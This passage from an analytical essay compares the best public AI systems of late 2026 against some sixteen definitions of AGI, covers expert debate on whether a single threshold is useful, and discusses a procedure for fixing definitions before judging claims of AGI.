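The table compares the best AI systems available to the public in late 2026 with each definition. A definition counts as met only if the evidence covers what the definition requires.

| Definition | Comparator | Main evidence | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | A man playing the same role | Models pass some versions | Met in some versions | Failure in long conversations with expert interrogators |
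| Emerging AGI | Unskilled adults | The chatbots of 2023 qualified | Met | Nothing likely |
| *Nature* comment | People, none of whom can do everything | Broad success in conversation, mathematics and research | Met | A stated minimum range of abilities that models lack |
| Competent AGI | Median skilled adult | Results depend on the quality required | Cannot be said | Testing skilled adults and AI on the same broad set of tasks |
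| Minimal AGI | Typical adults | Models learn poorly from long experience | Not met | Success at months of connected everyday tasks |
| 100-point test | Well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57 in 2025 | Not met | Full marks in all ten domains |
| Chollet's definition | People learning any skill | Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, weaker learning elsewhere | Not met | Learning unfamiliar work as efficiently as people do |
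| OpenAI's charter | People doing economically valuable work | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Not met | Outperforming people at work that earns most wages |
| Nilsson's employment test | Workers in ordinary jobs | Many physical jobs remain out of reach | Not met | Machines that can do those jobs |
| HLMI | Workers at every task | Employees still do better research work | Not met | Better and cheaper results at every task |
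| Ng's Turing-AGI test | Skilled worker over several days | No model met Epoch AI's standard in a similar trial | Cannot be said | Trials with feedback in jobs chosen at random |
| One-hour AGI | Most experts with an hour | Strong at software, weaker at judgement | Cannot be said | Timed comparisons in many fields |
| One-year AGI | Most experts with a year | Software horizon of about a work week | Not met | Better results than experts on year-long projects |
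| Full AGI | The whole range of human ability | Major mathematical results but poor research judgement | Not met | Exceptional work in many fields without such gaps |
| Transformative AI | None (growth of the economy) | Growth far below 20–30% a year | Not met | A change on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Self-sufficient AI population | None (survival without people) | People still run mines, power stations and chip factories | Not met | AI running the whole supply chain |
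| Superintelligence | All humans, separately or together | AI still does worse than employees at ordinary research | Not met | Outperforming the best people in nearly every field |

The best public systems clearly meet only the most permissive definitions. Better measurement alone could settle whether they also qualify as Competent AGI or one-hour AGI. Both definitions require success on "most" cognitive tasks, and nobody has compared models with suitable people on a broad enough set. METR's software results help little because software is one of AI's strongest subjects. In February, Epoch AI noted that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. If that still held in September, a 40-hour horizon in software would correspond to 24 minutes to one hour in visual computer use.

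OpenAI's charter also uses the word "most", but here the evidence is strong enough to reach a conclusion. The best model scored 41.3%, which is less than half even though the set of projects contains no physical labour. GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman was talking about, scored only about half as much. On the best public evidence, his statement was wrong under his own company's definition. That could change soon, since the record has more than doubled since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for the earlier Claude Fable 5.

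The verdict on Chollet's definition is less certain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience at a complex board game, but that was before GPT-6 Astra. More recently, according to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs at the hardest difficulty of *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy video game released in 2026, compared with an estimated 95% for top human players. The human players had months to practise and the model did not, so the comparison does not cleanly test learning efficiency. Fable 5.1's failure to learn a graphic style from many examples is more relevant to the definition, because designers regularly learn such styles.

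Shane Legg likewise treats minimal AGI as a future milestone. On November 25, 2026, Digg reported that he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg has suggested that full AGI would take another three to six years, so if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033.

In November, Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). These labels describe the system reasonably well, but a contract or a law needs something more definite.

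### Should there be a single threshold?

Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which one can point at from a distance without knowing exactly where its edges are. In the early 2000s, the term "AGI" was useful in the same way, because every existing system fell far short of every definition. AI now meets some definitions and falls well short of others, so such an imprecise term no longer helps. Toner thinks this was already true by 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but in most ways not at human level.

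Toner thinks the term "AGI" does harm because people believe they are discussing the same thing when they are not. One person may mean OpenAI's o3 with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third an AI that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. People mostly use the term to predict a sudden change in the world or to say that AI still has far to go. For the first purpose, Toner recommends naming the milestone that would cause the change, such as the full automation of AI research. For the second, Toner would say "superintelligence", which is still distant enough to indicate a direction. One reader replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing. The US Senate bill of 2025 supports this point, since many people would call its standard of performance AGI.

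In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea of a milestone as well as the word. They argue that no level of capability will suddenly transform the economy, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. Epoch AI's trial fits part of this argument. Hong and colleagues expect staff to hand each task to AI once it does that task acceptably, as they have partly done with basic charts. That would produce many small thresholds at different times rather than one large one. But if AI could do nearly all of AI research, progress might become much faster, so that threshold could matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary offices than for AI laboratories.

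Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dislikes the term for a different reason. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, so calling human-level AI "general" makes no sense. Demis Hassabis has replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would be able to solve any problem. LeCun's objection counts against the word "general", but the human level can still be a useful threshold even if humans are specialists.

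The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a vague threshold for AGI, arguing that people can prepare for it without agreeing on exactly what it is. He compares this to driving from New York to the San Francisco Bay Area. The driver knows to head west long before choosing between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose.

Irving and Toner agree that a vague definition of AGI is useful while AI is far from meeting it, so their dispute is mostly about how close AI has come. On the evidence in the table, AI is close enough that the choice of definition matters, because it has met some definitions and not others. A government deciding whether to train more safety researchers may still find a vague definition enough, since all the unmet definitions call for AI that is more capable than today's, more widely used, or both. A company that announces it has achieved AGI should say which definition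 it is using.

Another problem with a permissive threshold, Todd argues, is that insisting AGI already exists makes it sound unimportant, because people look around and see that little has changed. They may then fail to prepare for AI that could do almost everything people can. Todd would rather talk about AI that can automate coding, AI research, remote work, scientific research or the production of its own chips and power. In early 2026, Todd gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research before 2029. Forecasters can disagree about that number without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

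### Fixing definitions before judging claims

Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for choosing a definition before judging any claim that depends on it. Users first score each candidate definition on five criteria for its suitability in settling public disputes. They then audit who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, who checks the certification from outside and who may revise it. The aim is to let a government or other public body contest and change a definition it would otherwise have to adopt from an AI company. Aguilera Briones calls this capacity "definitional sovereignty".

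The case for the procedure draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that competent speakers keep disagreeing about some concepts in politics, art and morality because the words for them express approval as well as describing something. He called these concepts "essentially contested". Aguilera Briones thinks that "intelligence" is partly like this, so better evidence about AI systems will not by itself end the argument over AGI. This fits well with what happened in September, when people who had all seen GPT-6 Astra's public scores still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

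The procedure would stop almost immediately if applied to Huang's and Brockman's statements, because it scores only definitions precise enough to show what they measure, and neither executive gave one. The audit would also record that Brockman helps run the company that sells the model and that Huang's company sells the chips it needs.

The proposal is more useful for contracts and laws than for research. A ban on superintelligence needs a definition that somebody can apply, but a researcher can study whether a model deceives its users without deciding if the model is AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts this limit and says others still need to test the procedure. Two committees might score the same definition differently, and nobody has measured how often they would.

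Choosing the definition before testing would still leave a lot undecided. The same model scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. On Epoch AI's data-centre task, two models met the standard for a contractor but not for an employee. Anyone who wants a binding verdict therefore also has to choose the testing software, the standard of quality and the people to compare against before seeing the results.

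Fixing everything in advance is also risky. A committee that met in March 2026 might well have chosen ARC-AGI-3 as its test of AGI, since the best systems were then scoring below 1%. Six months later a model had a nearly perfect score, and the benchmark's designers were warning that this did not prove AGI. If the committee then changed the test, it would seem to be raising the standard because a model had met it. If it kept the test, it would have to certify as AGI a model that still could not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee on a single task. The committee could avoid some of this by deciding at the outset when it would revise the test, and by requiring success on several unrelated tests.
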